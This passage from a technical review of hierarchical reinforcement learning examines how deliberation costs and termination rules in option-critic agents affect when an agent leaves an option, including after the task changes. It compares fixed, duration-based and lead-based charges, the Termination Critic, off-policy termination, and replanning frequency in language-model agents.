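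| C | none | last as long as β allows | last as long as those of agent B |

Agent C would pick options at random less often than agent A, so that it spent the same share of its time on randomly picked options as agent B. All three would use λ = 0, to keep the cost out of the critic, and would update after the same number of steps whether or not an option had stopped. If C scored as well as B, exploration would be enough to explain the gain. If B scored higher, staying with options that weren't picked at random would have a benefit of its own. The match wouldn't be perfect, because the agents would still visit different states. Each version would also need many runs.

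Training on shared experience would remove the remaining difference in exploration. *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy* describes a way to learn values for one termination function while the agent follows another. Researchers could use it to train agents with different termination functions on the same recorded games. The paper argues that learning is faster with options that rarely stop, but the final solution is better with options that stop frequently.

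A simpler test would be to freeze an agent already trained with a deliberation cost and force it to stop its option at every step. If its score stayed the same, it would no longer need persistence to play well, and any benefit of the cost would have come during training. If its score fell, it would still depend on staying with its options, perhaps because its selector chooses poorly when it has to do so this often.

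## How late does a penalised agent leave an option that no longer helps?

An agent with a deliberation cost learns to stay with an option until the value of choosing again exceeds the value of continuing by more than η. This protects it from leaving good options by mistake, but can also keep it in a stale option, whose continuation is worth less than choosing again. How late the agent leaves depends on η, on how quickly it learns that the option has become worse, and on how quickly β then responds.

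### Leaving early never hurts if the values are right

The natural comparison is an agent that has no deliberation cost and follows the 1999 rule of leaving an option whenever Q(s,o) is below V(s). These early exits never lower the return, by the interruption theorem of Sutton and colleagues.

The proof compares two agents with the same options and the same selector. One runs every option until its own β stops it. The other leaves its first option early if it reaches a state where Q is below V, then behaves like the first agent. Until that state, both agents take the same actions and collect the same rewards. From there, the expected return is Q for the agent that continues and V, which is higher, for the agent that leaves. One early exit therefore cannot lower the expected return. The same argument applies to each later option in turn, so always leaving early when Q is below V cannot lower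 the expected return either, and raises it if the agent has any chance of reaching such a state.

The agent calculated Q and V on the assumption that it would never leave an option early, and it uses these old values throughout. It doesn't have to plan again, so Sutton and colleagues say the improvement takes almost no extra computation.

A navigation task on a continuous plane illustrates the theorem. The agent moves 0.01 units at a time in any direction and receives a reward of −1 for each step. It has seven options, each of which takes it straight to a landmark and can start only within a certain distance of that landmark. The best route that runs every option to its end takes 600 steps, because the agent has to touch each landmark before turning towards the next. With early exits, the agent cuts the corners and needs 474 steps. If it ignores the landmarks, its best path takes 425. Leaving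 options early removes 126 of the 175 unnecessary steps.

In the second example, the agent has to push a mass along a line from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at 1. The other brings it to rest at 2, but can start only once the mass is past 0.5. Running both options to their ends takes over 200 steps because the mass has to brake almost to a standstill halfway. An agent that can leave the first option early avoids this braking and takes 121 steps.

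With a charge of η, the agent loses part of this improvement. In the landmark task, η would be a number of steps, and the agent would cut a corner only if this saved more than η steps. The saving is largest when the next landmark first comes within range, and it shrinks to nothing as the agent reaches the current one. An agent that doesn't turn at the first opportunity therefore won't turn later, so the charge makes it miss small shortcuts altogether.

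In other tasks, the agent leaves late. Suppose that choosing again is worth 0.005 more than continuing at the first step, 0.010 more at the second, and so on. An agent without a penalty leaves at the first step, while an agent with a penalty of η = 0.02 leaves at the fifth, when the difference reaches 0.025.

### How much return the margin can cost

Call V − Q the gap. It is the option advantage with its sign reversed, so a stale option has a positive gap. A limit on the total loss from the margin follows from the definitions of Q, V and U, under these assumptions:

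- The agent knows the exact values of its own behaviour.
- The option policies and the selector stay fixed.
- λ is 0, so Q and V count only task reward.
- Training has finished, so β is 0 where the gap is at most η and 1 where it is larger.

On each arrival, the agent then gets either the better of Q and V or a value at most η below it:

U(s′,o) ≥ max(Q(s′,o), V(s′)) − η

The best termination rule for the same options and selector always takes the better of the two. Write its values as Q\* and V\*, and let L be the largest amount by which Q\* exceeds Q for any state and option. V\* cannot exceed V by more than L, because each is an average of option values with the same selector probabilities. On its next arrival, the agent is therefore at most L + η behind the best rule. That arrival is one step away, so the difference counts γ times as much now:

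L ≤ γ(L + η), and therefore L ≤ γη/(1 − γ)

With η = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.98. In a task that gives a reward of 1 on every step, the best return is 100, so the limit is about 2% of it. In a task whose only reward is 1 at the goal, the limit is higher than the best possible return, so it doesn't restrict how much of that return the agent can lose.

The agent can come close to this limit only by losing a little reward many times. Suppose a light alternates between red and green on every step. The "red" option earns 1 when the light is red and 0.961 when it is green, and the "green" option does the reverse. An agent that changes option on every step earns 1 each time, for a return of 100. An agent that never changes loses 0.039 on every second step, which adds up to 1.94. But its gap is never more than 0.0196, because switching gains 0.039 now but puts the agent in the wrong option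 on the next step. This gap is smaller than η = 0.02, so the agent learns to stay.

The margin does much less harm when one option becomes permanently worse. If the running option earns 0.001 less per step than another option would, the loss over the whole future is 0.1, and the gap includes all of it, so the agent leaves. It stays only if the option loses less than 0.0002 per step, which keeps the total loss below 0.02. An agent with correct values will therefore not stay indefinitely in an option that is much worse overall, even if the loss on each step is small.

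With λ = γ, a similar limit holds for a different reason. An agent that finds the best rule for reward minus charges can lose at most η of task reward for each termination it avoids, after discounting. The limit is again 1.98 if the rule that is best for task reward alone stops on every step, and about 0.2 if that rule stops on only one step in ten.

An agent can also keep a bad option because it is far from the goal. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, every option is worth less than 0.02 when the agent is 38 or more moves away. The difference in value between options there cannot exceed η = 0.02, so the agent will keep an option that leads in the wrong direction. The ratio of η to the state values, which Harb and colleagues use to explain differences between games, can therefore also vary within a task, and in a large maze it is highest far from the goal.

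### Learning that the option has become worse

These limits assume correct values, but after a task changes, the agent's values are out of date. Suppose an option was worth 1.0 and its alternative 0.9. A change lowers the first option's value to 0.8 and leaves the alternative as it was. The true gap is now 0.1. If each update moves the critic's estimate a tenth of the way to the correct value, the estimated gap exceeds η after this many updates:

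| η | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 14 |
| 0.09 | 29 |
| 0.10 | never |

Most of the delay at η = 0.02 comes from the critic, since even an agent without a charge would need seven updates to leave the option. A margin close to the true gap makes the agent wait much longer, because the critic's estimate moves more slowly as it approaches the correct value.

Real agents usually need more updates than this. The critic learns a state's value partly from its own estimate for the next state, so a change near the goal can take many visits to affect the estimates for distant states.

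The agent can take even longer to discover that an alternative has become better. A tabular agent updates only the running option, so it has to try the other one to find out. Suppose the selector picks at random one time in ten, from eight options. It then randomly picks any particular option about once in 80 choices. That takes 80 steps on average if options last one step and 800 if they last ten, although in the second case the agent gets ten steps of experience with the option. A deliberation cost therefore delays this discovery by making options last longer, as well as requiring a larger gap before the agent leaves.

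### A termination probability that has been low for a long time

Once the estimated gap exceeds η, each update raises β, but the increases may be tiny. The sigmoid's factor β(1 − β) is 0.25 at β = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at β = 0.01, so the same error in the option's value changes the sigmoid's parameter about 25 times as much at the higher β.

For an agent with one termination parameter per state and option, it is possible to calculate how long β takes to recover. Let T be the sum of A + η over all the agent's arrivals in the state with that option running, and let β start at 0.5. If each update is small, β satisfies

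2 ln(β/(1 − β)) + β/(1 − β) − (1 − β)/β = −αT

β therefore depends only on the learning rate α and the running total T. Whatever the agent added to T while the option was good, it has to subtract before β returns to 0.5. The table uses the learning rate of 0.25 from the original four-rooms agents and assumes that the option has become clearly stale, with a gap of 0.22 and η = 0.02, so that each arrival subtracts 0.2 from T.

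| β when the option becomes stale | β(1 − β) | T | Arrivals needed to return to β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 53 | 270 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 433 | 2,160 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 4,051 | 20,300 |

If an option is exactly as good as choosing again, the charge alone adds η to T on each arrival. After 10,000 arrivals at η = 0.02, T is 200 and β has fallen to about 0.02. If the option then becomes stale by the same amount as in the table, the agent needs another 1,000 arrivals to bring β back to 0.5. Doubling either η or the number of earlier arrivals would double T and roughly double this delay. T also keeps growing after the change until the critic's estimate of the gap exceeds η.

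The agent can leave the option before β reaches 0.5, because it stops with probability β at each arrival. If β is 0.02 in every state, an option lasts 50 steps on average. But β takes 2,160 arrivals to rise from 0.01 to 0.5, and it stays below 0.1 for about the first 1,900.

These counts don't apply directly to A2OC, because its termination functions share most of one network, so an update in one state also affects others. That could make β recover much faster, or raise it in states where the option is still good. The network's output is also a sigmoid, so it is equally flat near 0 and 1, but some Atari agents recovered from a termination rate of 100%, so the flatness doesn't always prevent β from changing.

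Harb and colleagues trained and evaluated each Atari agent on a single game, without changing the task partway through, so their scores don't measure any of these delays. A researcher could measure each delay separately in a grid small enough to solve exactly, by moving the goal and recording when the true gap in each state first exceeds zero, when it exceeds η, when the agent's estimate of it exceeds η, and when β rises above 0.5. The first interval between these events is the delay from the margin, the second is the delay from the critic, and the third is the delay from the sigmoid.

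### The same margin with noise and with a stale option

A margin is most useful when the agent's estimates are noisy. Suppose an agent is in the middle of a corridor, ten steps from the exit at each end. Reaching an exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. One option leads to the left exit and another to the right. The agent picks left and takes a step, so the left exit is now 9 steps away and the right one is 11. Continuing left is worth 0.99^9, or 0.914, and turning back is worth 0.99^11, or 0.895.

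For simplicity, suppose the agent leaves its option as soon as the estimated gap exceeds η. On each step, the estimate has a new, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The table gives the probability that this error makes the agent turn back.

| Steps taken | Value of going on | Value of turning back | Turns back, η = 0 | Turns back, η = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.914 | 0.895 | 18.2% | 2.8% |
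| 2 | 0.923 | 0.886 | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.878 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The agent turns back at least once on about 21% of its trips without a margin, and on 3% with η = 0.02. Turning back lowers the return by 0.018 after one step and by 0.036 after two, so the margin avoids an average loss of about 0.004 per trip.

Now suppose the estimates are correct, but the reward at the left exit drops to 0.96 just after the agent has taken its first step to the left. Going on is now worth 0.877 and turning back is still worth 0.895. The gap of 0.018 is less than η, so the agent goes on and loses that amount. One step later the two exits are almost equally good, and after that the left one is better, so the agent never turns back. If the reward had dropped to 0.95, the gap would have been 0.027, and the agent would have turned back immediately.

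With this margin, the agent stays with its option when the gap is 0.018, whether the gap is real or comes from an error. In this corridor, η = 0.02 is therefore worth using only if fewer than about one trip in six has a drop like the one to 0.96, and the rest are noisy trips with equal rewards.

If no estimate of Q or V is ever wrong by more than ε, the estimated gap is wrong by at most 2ε. A margin of 2ε then ensures that the agent never leaves an option that is better than choosing again. But the agent may also keep an option with a true gap of up to 4ε, because the estimate could be 2ε too low. Preventing every mistaken exit can therefore delay useful exits, even when η matches the size of the errors.

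Option-critic is less sensitive to individual errors than the agent in the corridor, because it adjusts β a little at a time and independent errors partly cancel. A margin helps it more with errors that last for many updates, such as an early overestimate of another option's value.

### When the world changes quickly

How often options become stale depends on how fast the environment changes. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied how the speed of change affects the best degree of commitment, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where targets appear and disappear while an agent tries to score points. A bold agent carries out its whole plan before reconsidering it, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

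Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time on planning that rarely changed what they did. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, since they could abandon a target that had disappeared or go after a new one.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose an agent makes a new plan every k steps, at a cost of C. On each step, there is a small probability p that something changes and makes the current plan lose ℓ per step until the agent plans again. A change comes halfway through the interval on average, so the old plan stays in use for about k/2 more steps. The expected loss per step is roughly

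C/k + pℓk/2

which is smallest at k = √(2C/(pℓ)). With C = 0.02, ℓ = 0.01 and one change per 1,000 steps, the agent should plan about every 63 steps. If the world changes four times as often, it should plan twice as often, about every 32 steps.

An agent with a deliberation cost computes β on every step, so it can respond to a large change immediately, but it ignores a small one. This makes it neither bold nor cautious in Kinny and Georgeff's sense. It can respond appropriately only if it can observe the change and has learned what the change means. If a target disappears in plain view and the agent has encountered this situation in training, its values and β can already be right for the new state. If the rules of the task change without any visible sign, the agent has to relearn both.

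Tileworld keeps changing while the agent plans, so the agent has a reason to stay with its plan even if its judgements are perfect. Atari agents don't have this reason, because the selector picks an option without delaying the game.

### How often a language model should replan

Commitment can also help a language model that has to follow a plan over many steps. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied agents that write a short plan in words and use it to choose actions. At each step, the agent keeps its plan or writes a new one. Paglieri and colleagues define the planning advantage as the expected gain in value from replacing the current plan, which is the gap V − Q with plans in place of options. In their framework, the agent should replan only if this gain exceeds the cost.

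They divide that cost into the tokens the model writes, the time it takes and the instability from changing plans too often. The objective penalises only the tokens separately. Instability lowers the task reward by itself, for instance when the agent alternates between two subgoals.

Their main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools, fights off creatures, and earns a reward for each of 22 achievements. The first three rows of the table show results for Llama-3.3-70B without extra training, averaged over 100 games. The last two rows show results for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B after training.

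| Model | When it plans | Reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70B, untrained | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, trained | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, trained | when it chooses to | 0.387 | 1,714 |

Planning every four steps gave the large model about 10% more reward than never planning. Planning on every step used more than three times as many tokens and lost most of that gain. Crafter waits for the agent's move, so the time spent on planning can't explain the loss.

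A second task supports instability as the explanation. The agent had to find a target in a network of nodes while seeing only the nearby part. Paglieri and colleagues counted how often it returned to the node it had visited two steps earlier. Agents that planned on every step did this most often, which resembles the needless turning back in the corridor. Agents that never planned also backtracked a lot. Paglieri and colleagues add that frequent planning adds more text to the model's input, which may distract it from what matters.

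They describe the best frequency as a "Goldilocks" zone between the extremes and report the same trend in other models and tasks. Some of their results fit this description poorly. In the network task, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse the more it planned, and its best results came from never planning or from planning every 16 steps, which usually meant a single plan at the start. The untrained 8B model's performance also fell sharply as it planned more, in both Crafter and a text-based game. Too much planning hurt in most of these tests, but it is less certain that an agent always needs to replan.

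When asked to plan only when necessary, the models often planned at every step or not at all. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the 8B model in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the 70B model, which had planned at intervals of 2 to 12 steps, and then learned from reward. The second stage raised the average time it kept a plan from 13 to 23 steps, and the median from 12 to 14. In one game, the trained agent interrupted its task to find food because its health was low, then made a new plan to continue the game.

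Another language model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether the agent dropped its plans for good reasons. After the second stage, the agent completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16%, and replaced 41% for a reason that the judge accepted, up from 35%. The agent neither finished the other 39% in that time nor had an accepted reason to replace them. Some of these may have been longer plans that were still useful, so the figure does not measure how often the agent followed a stale plan.

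Penalising planning caused some of the same difficulties as a deliberation cost. In early experiments, Paglieri and colleagues penalised frequent planning, invalid actions and long responses, and the agents often stopped planning entirely. They removed these penalties from the main training. In a separate test, penalties of 0.001 and 0.005 per token made the agents plan less often and write shorter plans, but hardly affected the score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent no longer needs to write out all of its reasoning. Even without a planning penalty, an agent planned only once, at the start of the game, when training let the model move too far from its starting behaviour.

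Paglieri and colleagues expect plans to become outdated faster when the environment changes unpredictably, the plans are very detailed, or the planner is inaccurate. Their experiments show that replanning too often can hurt performance, but they didn't vary the speed of change, so the results don't show how the best replanning frequency depends on it. The Tileworld results address that question directly, but the agents were designed by hand to be bold or cautious and did not learn when to reconsider.

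## Can options be kept long without holding on to bad ones?

A fixed deliberation cost applies to good and bad options alike, so it discourages useful exits as well as mistaken ones. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*, the cost can speed up learning but may leave the agent with a suboptimal policy. To avoid this, some researchers vary the cost with the option's age or value. Others drop the cost and keep options long in a different way.

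### A charge that shrinks with the option's age

Leal, Melchiades and Ramos (2025), in *A Flexible Approach to Deliberation Cost in the Option-Critic Architecture*, wanted a charge that nobody has to tune. They replaced the constant with

η = 1/(1 + κ)

and describe κ as the time the agent has spent in its current option. A new option therefore has a charge of 1, which falls to 0.5 after one step, 0.09 after ten and 0.02 after 49. The agent adds the charge to the option advantage when it updates β and leaves it out of the critic, as with λ = 0. Mann and colleagues had also allowed their penalty to depend on how long an option had been running.

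This formula makes an option hard to leave early and easier to leave later. Suppose an option has just started and choosing again is worth 0.1 more than continuing. The charge outweighs this gap until the option has run for ten steps. If the gap is 0.02, it takes 50 steps. But if an option becomes stale after 60 steps, the charge is below 0.02 by then, so the same gap raises β immediately. The agent can't learn this timing exactly, because β depends on the state and not on κ. Each state's β reflects the average charge over all the agent's arrivals there.

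The formula has no parameter to tune, but its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, no gap can be larger than 1, so the agent can't learn to leave an option that has just started, however bad it is. In a task with returns in the thousands, a charge of at most 1 may have almost no effect.

The printed pseudocode also differs from this description. It changes κ only when an option terminates, adding 1 if the option matches the previous one and resetting κ to 0 if it doesn't. An option that runs for 50 steps without stopping would therefore keep the charge it started with. The agent also stores its newly chosen option as the "previous" one before it next compares the two, so they nearly always match. An agent that followed the pseudocode literally would raise κ at almost every termination, and the charge would fade however long the options lasted. The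 update for β also has a plus sign where the derivation requires a minus. The code behind the experiments may be free of these errors, but anyone who reimplements the method has to decide which version to follow.

Leal and colleagues ran each method ten times on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and making two simulated robots run. The table gives the average reward during training.

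| Task | No charge | Duration-based charge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 329 | 415 | 26% |
| Lunar Lander | 191 | 226 | 18% |
| Ant | 681 | 1,287 | 89% |
| Half Cheetah | 1,738 | 2,001 | 15% |

The table has no error margins and no agents with a fixed charge, so it doesn't show whether varying the charge is better than keeping it constant. In the four rooms, Leal and colleagues also moved the goal partway through training. Agents with the duration-based charge recovered faster than agents without one. A charge therefore doesn't always slow adaptation, although these agents were already doing better before the goal moved.

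Leal and colleagues warn that a rapid rise in one option's persistence can make the agent depend too much on that option. They suggest smoothing κ with a moving average or adjusting it according to the return. Murphy mentions another remedy, the Interest Option-Critic, which learns where each option may start. This keeps the selector from using one option everywhere.

### A charge equal to the option's lead

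An option's age doesn't show whether it is still the best choice. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher base the charge on the option's value instead. The charge is the current option's lead over its best rival, or zero if it has no lead:

C(s,o) = max(0, Q(s,o) − max Q(s,o′))

where the inner maximum covers every option o′ other than o. They call this the opportunity cost of leaving, because it is the value the agent would lose by moving to the next best option. Harb and colleagues had already suggested treating the deliberation cost as a missed opportunity, but they were thinking of environments that keep changing while the agent deliberates.

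In the earlier example, two options are worth 10 and 9.6, and the selector picks the better one 95% of the time. The better option's charge is 0.4 and the worse one's is 0. Adding these to the option advantages gives +0.42 and −0.38, so the agent learns to keep the better option and leave the worse one. A fixed η of 0.5 encourages the agent to keep the better option about as strongly, but also makes it keep the worse one. The new charge also scales with the rewards, since making every reward ten times as large makes every lead ten times as large.

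With a greedy selector, the sum of advantage and charge has a simple form. If the option leads, its advantage is zero and its charge is the lead. If it trails, its charge is zero and its advantage is minus the shortfall. In both cases, ignoring a small correction for discounting,

A(s,o) + C(s,o) = Q(s,o) − max Q(s,o′)

Without a charge, a greedy selector can only raise β. With the new charge, a lead lowers β by as much as an equal shortfall raises it. Random errors in the estimates then tend to cancel over many visits. In the two-option example, the better option's β now tends to rise only if the agent misranks the options on more than half of its visits, compared with one in twenty without a charge.

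However, the agent has no margin for error when another option looks slightly better. If two options are almost equal, the sum is close to zero and errors determine whether β rises or falls. The lead-based charge would therefore do little to lengthen options on the straight paths in Amidar, where a small fixed η probably lengthened them the most. The charge also leaves out the computation needed to choose an option, so the agent would learn to stop even when the gain is too small to justify that computation. Adding a small constant to the lead would restore a margin, but also some of the delay that a margin causes.

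### When the leading option falls behind

Once an option falls behind, its charge should drop to zero, which removes the delay caused by the margin. The agent still has to correct its values and then raise β. It also has to lower the charge. Because it learns C gradually, an outdated charge can persist for a while after the environment changes, according to Ammoura and colleagues.

If the charge disappears when an option becomes stale, a large earlier lead can even leave β very low and slow to recover. Consider an agent with a greedy selector and a separate termination parameter for each state and option. An option leads by 0.1 during 1,000 arrivals in some state, then trails by 0.1. Even if the agent's values and this charge adjust immediately, β takes about another 1,000 arrivals to return to its starting level, because the later updates have to cancel the earlier ones. With a fixed η of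 0.02, β takes about 250 arrivals, because each early arrival adds only 0.02 to the total that must be cancelled and each later one removes 0.08.

### Why return can't set the charge

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* suggested that agents should learn η themselves. The obvious way would be to adjust the charge in whatever direction improves the agent's return after charges. Ammoura and colleagues show why this fails. If J⁰ is the return from task reward alone, the return after charges is

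J = J⁰ − E[ Σ γ^t β C ]

where E is the average over episodes and the sum covers every arrival in a new state. When the agent works out how to change the charge, it treats its own policies and β as fixed. J⁰ then doesn't depend on C, so every reduction in the charge increases J. For example, an agent that pays 0.02 at ten terminations loses 0.2 if we ignore discounting. Halving the charge saves 0.1, and removing it saves the full 0.2. The charge therefore falls to zero wherever the agent might terminate.

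The calculation leaves out the benefit of a deliberation cost, which comes from changing how the agent learns to behave. A designer can still find a useful η by training a separate agent with each of several values and comparing the agents' task rewards, as Harb and colleagues did. This takes many training runs, whereas the new method needs only one.

Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the charge on a separate objective. After each step, the agent calculates the running option's lead from its current value estimates and moves C part of the way towards it. It treats the lead as a fixed number during this update, so it can't reduce the error by changing the values. But the agent also subtracts the expected charge, βC, from the reward that the critic learns from, so the charge affects the option values, which in turn determine the charge. It isn't known whether the charge and the values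 always converge.

### Shorter paths in the four rooms

Ammoura and colleagues compared five kinds of agent in a version of the four rooms where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. They trained ten agents of each kind for 5,000 episodes and tested each on 100 more. Every agent reached the goal in every test. The table shows averages per episode and, for path length, the standard deviation across the ten agents.

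| Charge | Steps to goal | Terminations | Switches | Steps per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 ± 9.1 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 1.46 |
| Fixed, η = 0.005 | 33.0 ± 20.6 | 18.5 | 10.3 | 1.73 |
| Fixed, η = 0.01 | 30.2 ± 8.6 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 2.33 |
| Duration-based | 68.7 ± 36.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 27.3 |
| Lead-based | 19.1 ± 4.9 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 2.99 |

Agents with the lead-based charge took 28% fewer steps than those without a charge. The difference is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real, though ten agents per method is a small sample.

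The agents trained with a deliberation cost kept their options twice as long as the agents trained without one, but switched only slightly less often, about 26 times per 100 steps compared with 28. Their options lasted longer mainly because they less often ended an option and then selected the same one again. Ending and reselecting an option doesn't change an agent's path, so their shorter paths must have another cause, such as better-timed switches or better option policies.

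The long paths under the duration-based charge may come from its initial value of 1, which is as large as the reward for reaching the goal. These agents had little chance of learning to leave an option soon after starting it. Policy necrosis may have made the paths even longer. The agents used a temperature of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.25, so each update multiplied an action's advantage by 25 before it affected the probabilities. This factor is a tenth of that for the original option-critic agents, but it could still make a policy settle on a bad action too early. An agent that switches only once per episode has few chances to escape from such a policy.

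### After the goal moves in Pinball

Ammoura and colleagues used the ball-steering task Pinball to test how agents adapt. They trained agents on one layout for 250 episodes, then moved the goal in one test and changed the obstacles in another, and trained for 250 more episodes. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the ball reached the goal, for ten agents of each kind, all with γ = 0.999.

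| Episodes | Fixed, η = 0.02 | Duration-based | Lead-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout, all 250 | 92.6 ± 10.2 | 95.3 ± 3.6 | 99.2 ± 0.4 |
| Goal moved, first 10 | 18.0 ± 38.2 | 15.0 ± 26.8 | 52.0 ± 27.4 |
| Goal moved, all 250 | 87.8 ± 6.3 | 89.3 ± 11.0 | 96.8 ± 3.7 |
| Obstacles changed, first 10 | 87.0 ± 30.9 | 74.0 ± 31.7 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Obstacles changed, all 250 | 98.8 ± 2.3 | 96.1 ± 7.3 | 99.9 ± 0.2 |

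The largest difference came just after the goal moved, when agents with the lead-based charge succeeded in 52% of episodes, those with the fixed charge in 18%, and the rest in 15%. The success rates of the ten fixed-charge agents had a standard deviation of 38.2 percentage points. Each agent played ten episodes, so its success rate is a multiple of 10%. The only set of ten such rates with this mean and standard deviation has one agent succeeding every time, one succeeding eight times, and the other eight always failing. All the agents in the table eventually recovered, reaching 90% success over some stretch of 20 episodes.

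Ammoura and colleagues attribute the faster recovery to the shrinking charge. After the goal moves, the old options lose value, so their leads shrink, the charge shrinks with them, and the agent is freer to leave. This is plausible, but the agents with the lead-based charge had also learned faster on the original layout, averaging 866 steps per episode compared with 1,458 for the fixed charge. They may learn faster in general, including after a change. Recording the charge and how long options lasted before and after the move would help separate these explanations.

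The experiment also can't show that a fixed charge slows adaptation, because no agent in Pinball went without a charge. The fixed charge may have had almost no effect. Agents gained 10,000 points for reaching the goal, and lost 5 points for each push on the ball and 1 for each step without a push. Unless the agents learned from rescaled rewards, η = 0.02 was a fiftieth of the smallest step penalty, and even the duration-based charge could never exceed that penalty. Both groups probably behaved much like agents without a charge, so the comparison may show the benefit of having a charge of a suitable size more than the benefit of removing it from stale options.

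To test whether the lead-based charge helps agents drop stale options, researchers could compare it with fixed charges of, say, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points, moving the goal only after all the agents have reached the same level of performance. They could also vary the length of training before the move. If β recovers slowly after an option has been in the lead for a long time, the advantage of the lead-based charge should shrink as this training gets longer.

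### Options with predictable endings

Agents trained with any of these deliberation costs still learn when to stop an option by comparing option values. In the Termination Critic, Harutyunyan and colleagues had already trained only the option policies directly on task reward. They trained β to make the option end in a small, predictable set of states.

They measure predictability by the entropy of the option's final state:

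H = −Σ P(x|o) log P(x|o)

P(x|o) is the probability that option o ends in state x, averaged over the states where the agent starts it. An option that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of zero. The entropy is 1 bit if the option ends in either of two doorways equally often, and 6.7 bits if it is equally likely to end in any of the 104 free cells of the four rooms. An option that stops after one step ends next to where it started, so its final states are about as scattered as its starting states. Minimizing entropy therefore discourages one-step options, even with no penalty for stopping.

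The agent learns a model of where each option ends from each starting state. The model has the same recursive form as a value function, because the option either stops in the current state or moves to another and ends wherever it would end from there. The agent can therefore learn it from experience, as a critic learns values. When an option stops, the agent raises β in each state along the way where the option ends more often than in the actual final state, and lowers β where it ends less often. Suppose an option ends in a doorway 60% of the time and in a particular cell in the middle of the room 5% of the time. If the agent passes through the cell and stops in the doorway, the main term of the update for the cell is log(0.05/0.60), or −2.5, so β falls there. Another term corrects for the option's starting state.

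The option therefore becomes even more likely to end in states where it already often ends. The objective doesn't favour useful final states, since any single final state gives an entropy of zero. In a small test problem, β concentrated on the state the agent visited most, as long as β's initial value there wasn't too low. The objective also wouldn't penalise an option that never stops, because such an option has no final state. Harutyunyan and colleagues didn't see this happen, but they had no general way to rule it out.

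In the four rooms, the Termination Critic performed better than A2OC throughout training when results were averaged over a range of settings, including several deliberation costs for A2OC. The goal moved among eight locations every 20 episodes. The selector's value estimates took the goal's location into account, but the option policies and β did not. The Termination Critic's options usually stopped in small regions, while A2OC's termination probabilities tended towards 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere.

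The learned options also made planning faster. Harutyunyan and colleagues added sets of four options to the primitive actions, ran ten rounds of value iteration for every possible goal, and averaged the resulting values. Sets with more predictable endings generally did better. Options from the Termination Critic performed about as well as the better hand-made sets with random destinations, while A2OC's options were only slightly better than primitive actions alone. Even options with random policies and random stopping helped a little.

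When the goal moves, a stale option runs to its usual end, and the selector can then choose a better one. The move shouldn't change the agent's β, so β doesn't have to recover from a very low level. But the agent can't leave the option earlier, however much better another option would be. A designer could allow early exits by adding the 1999 rule while β continued to learn from the entropy objective.

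A β that doesn't depend on the task may also limit performance, because the right time to end an option in one task can be too early or too late in another. Wulfmeier and colleagues tested this on several block-stacking tasks, using a different learning method. When the termination functions weren't given the task the robot had to perform, training was slightly faster at first, but the final results were worse.

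*Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) also uses a reward-independent objective, but one that encourages diversity. If the objective rewarded only predictable endings, every option could end in the same place. The method estimates which option the agent was following from the option's start and end states, and uses that estimate to train β to end different options in different places. It doesn't need a full model of where each option ends, which makes it practical in more environments.

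### Long options for learning, short ones for acting

The surest way to avoid stale options is to end the current option at every step. Liu and Jing show that an agent that does this is equivalent to an ordinary agent whose actions are pairs of an option and a primitive action. With a suitable method of exploration, its total loss grows only roughly as the square root of the number of steps. But the agent loses the help that long options provide during learning.

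In *Learning with Options that Terminate Off-Policy*, the agent follows its options with one termination probability, ζ, while it learns the values that would apply with another, β. If ζ is low and β is high, the agent explores with long options but learns how to act with short ones. The method assumes that someone has already supplied the options, perhaps as rules of thumb or from an earlier task.

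Suppose the agent runs an option for ten steps, although an agent with β = 1 would have chosen again at every step. For each step, the learning agent moves its estimate towards r + γU(s′,o), where it calculates the arrival value U with β, not ζ. It also uses the rewards from later in the run, but only as far as the agent it is learning about would have stayed with the same option. On passing through each state, it multiplies the weight of everything that follows by

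c = 1 − β + β μ(o|s)

With β = 1, this is the probability that the selector would pick the same option again. Later rewards keep most of their weight if that probability is 0.95 but hardly count if it is 0.05, because the other agent would probably have chosen a different option.

The paper proves that raising β can never make the solution worse if the options are fixed and the selector is greedy. In each state the agent reaches, stopping gives the value of the best option, which is at least as high as the current option's value. Raising β puts more weight on stopping, so it can't reduce any value. This proof applies to the final solution. During training in complex tasks, the paper predicts that an intermediate β will work better, because an agent that chooses more often has more chances to make mistakes.

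One experiment used a 10 × 10 grid with the goal in a corner and small cliffs along the edges. Reaching the goal earned the agent 10 points, and hitting a cliff lost it 2. Each of the four options moved the agent straight in one direction until it reached an edge, so an agent that ran them to the end always hit a cliff. The best route stayed inside the grid and required the agent to switch options before they finished. Only agents trained with the new method found better routes than were possible by running every option to the end, and they improved as β increased.

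The result in Pinball was less clear. Learning was much faster with long options, and β = 1 gave slightly better final performance, although intermediate values did best overall. But an agent that learned the ordinary values of long options and stopped them early only during testing did about as well. The paper suggests that Pinball has many good solutions of similar value, so accurate estimates matter less there than in the grid with cliffs.

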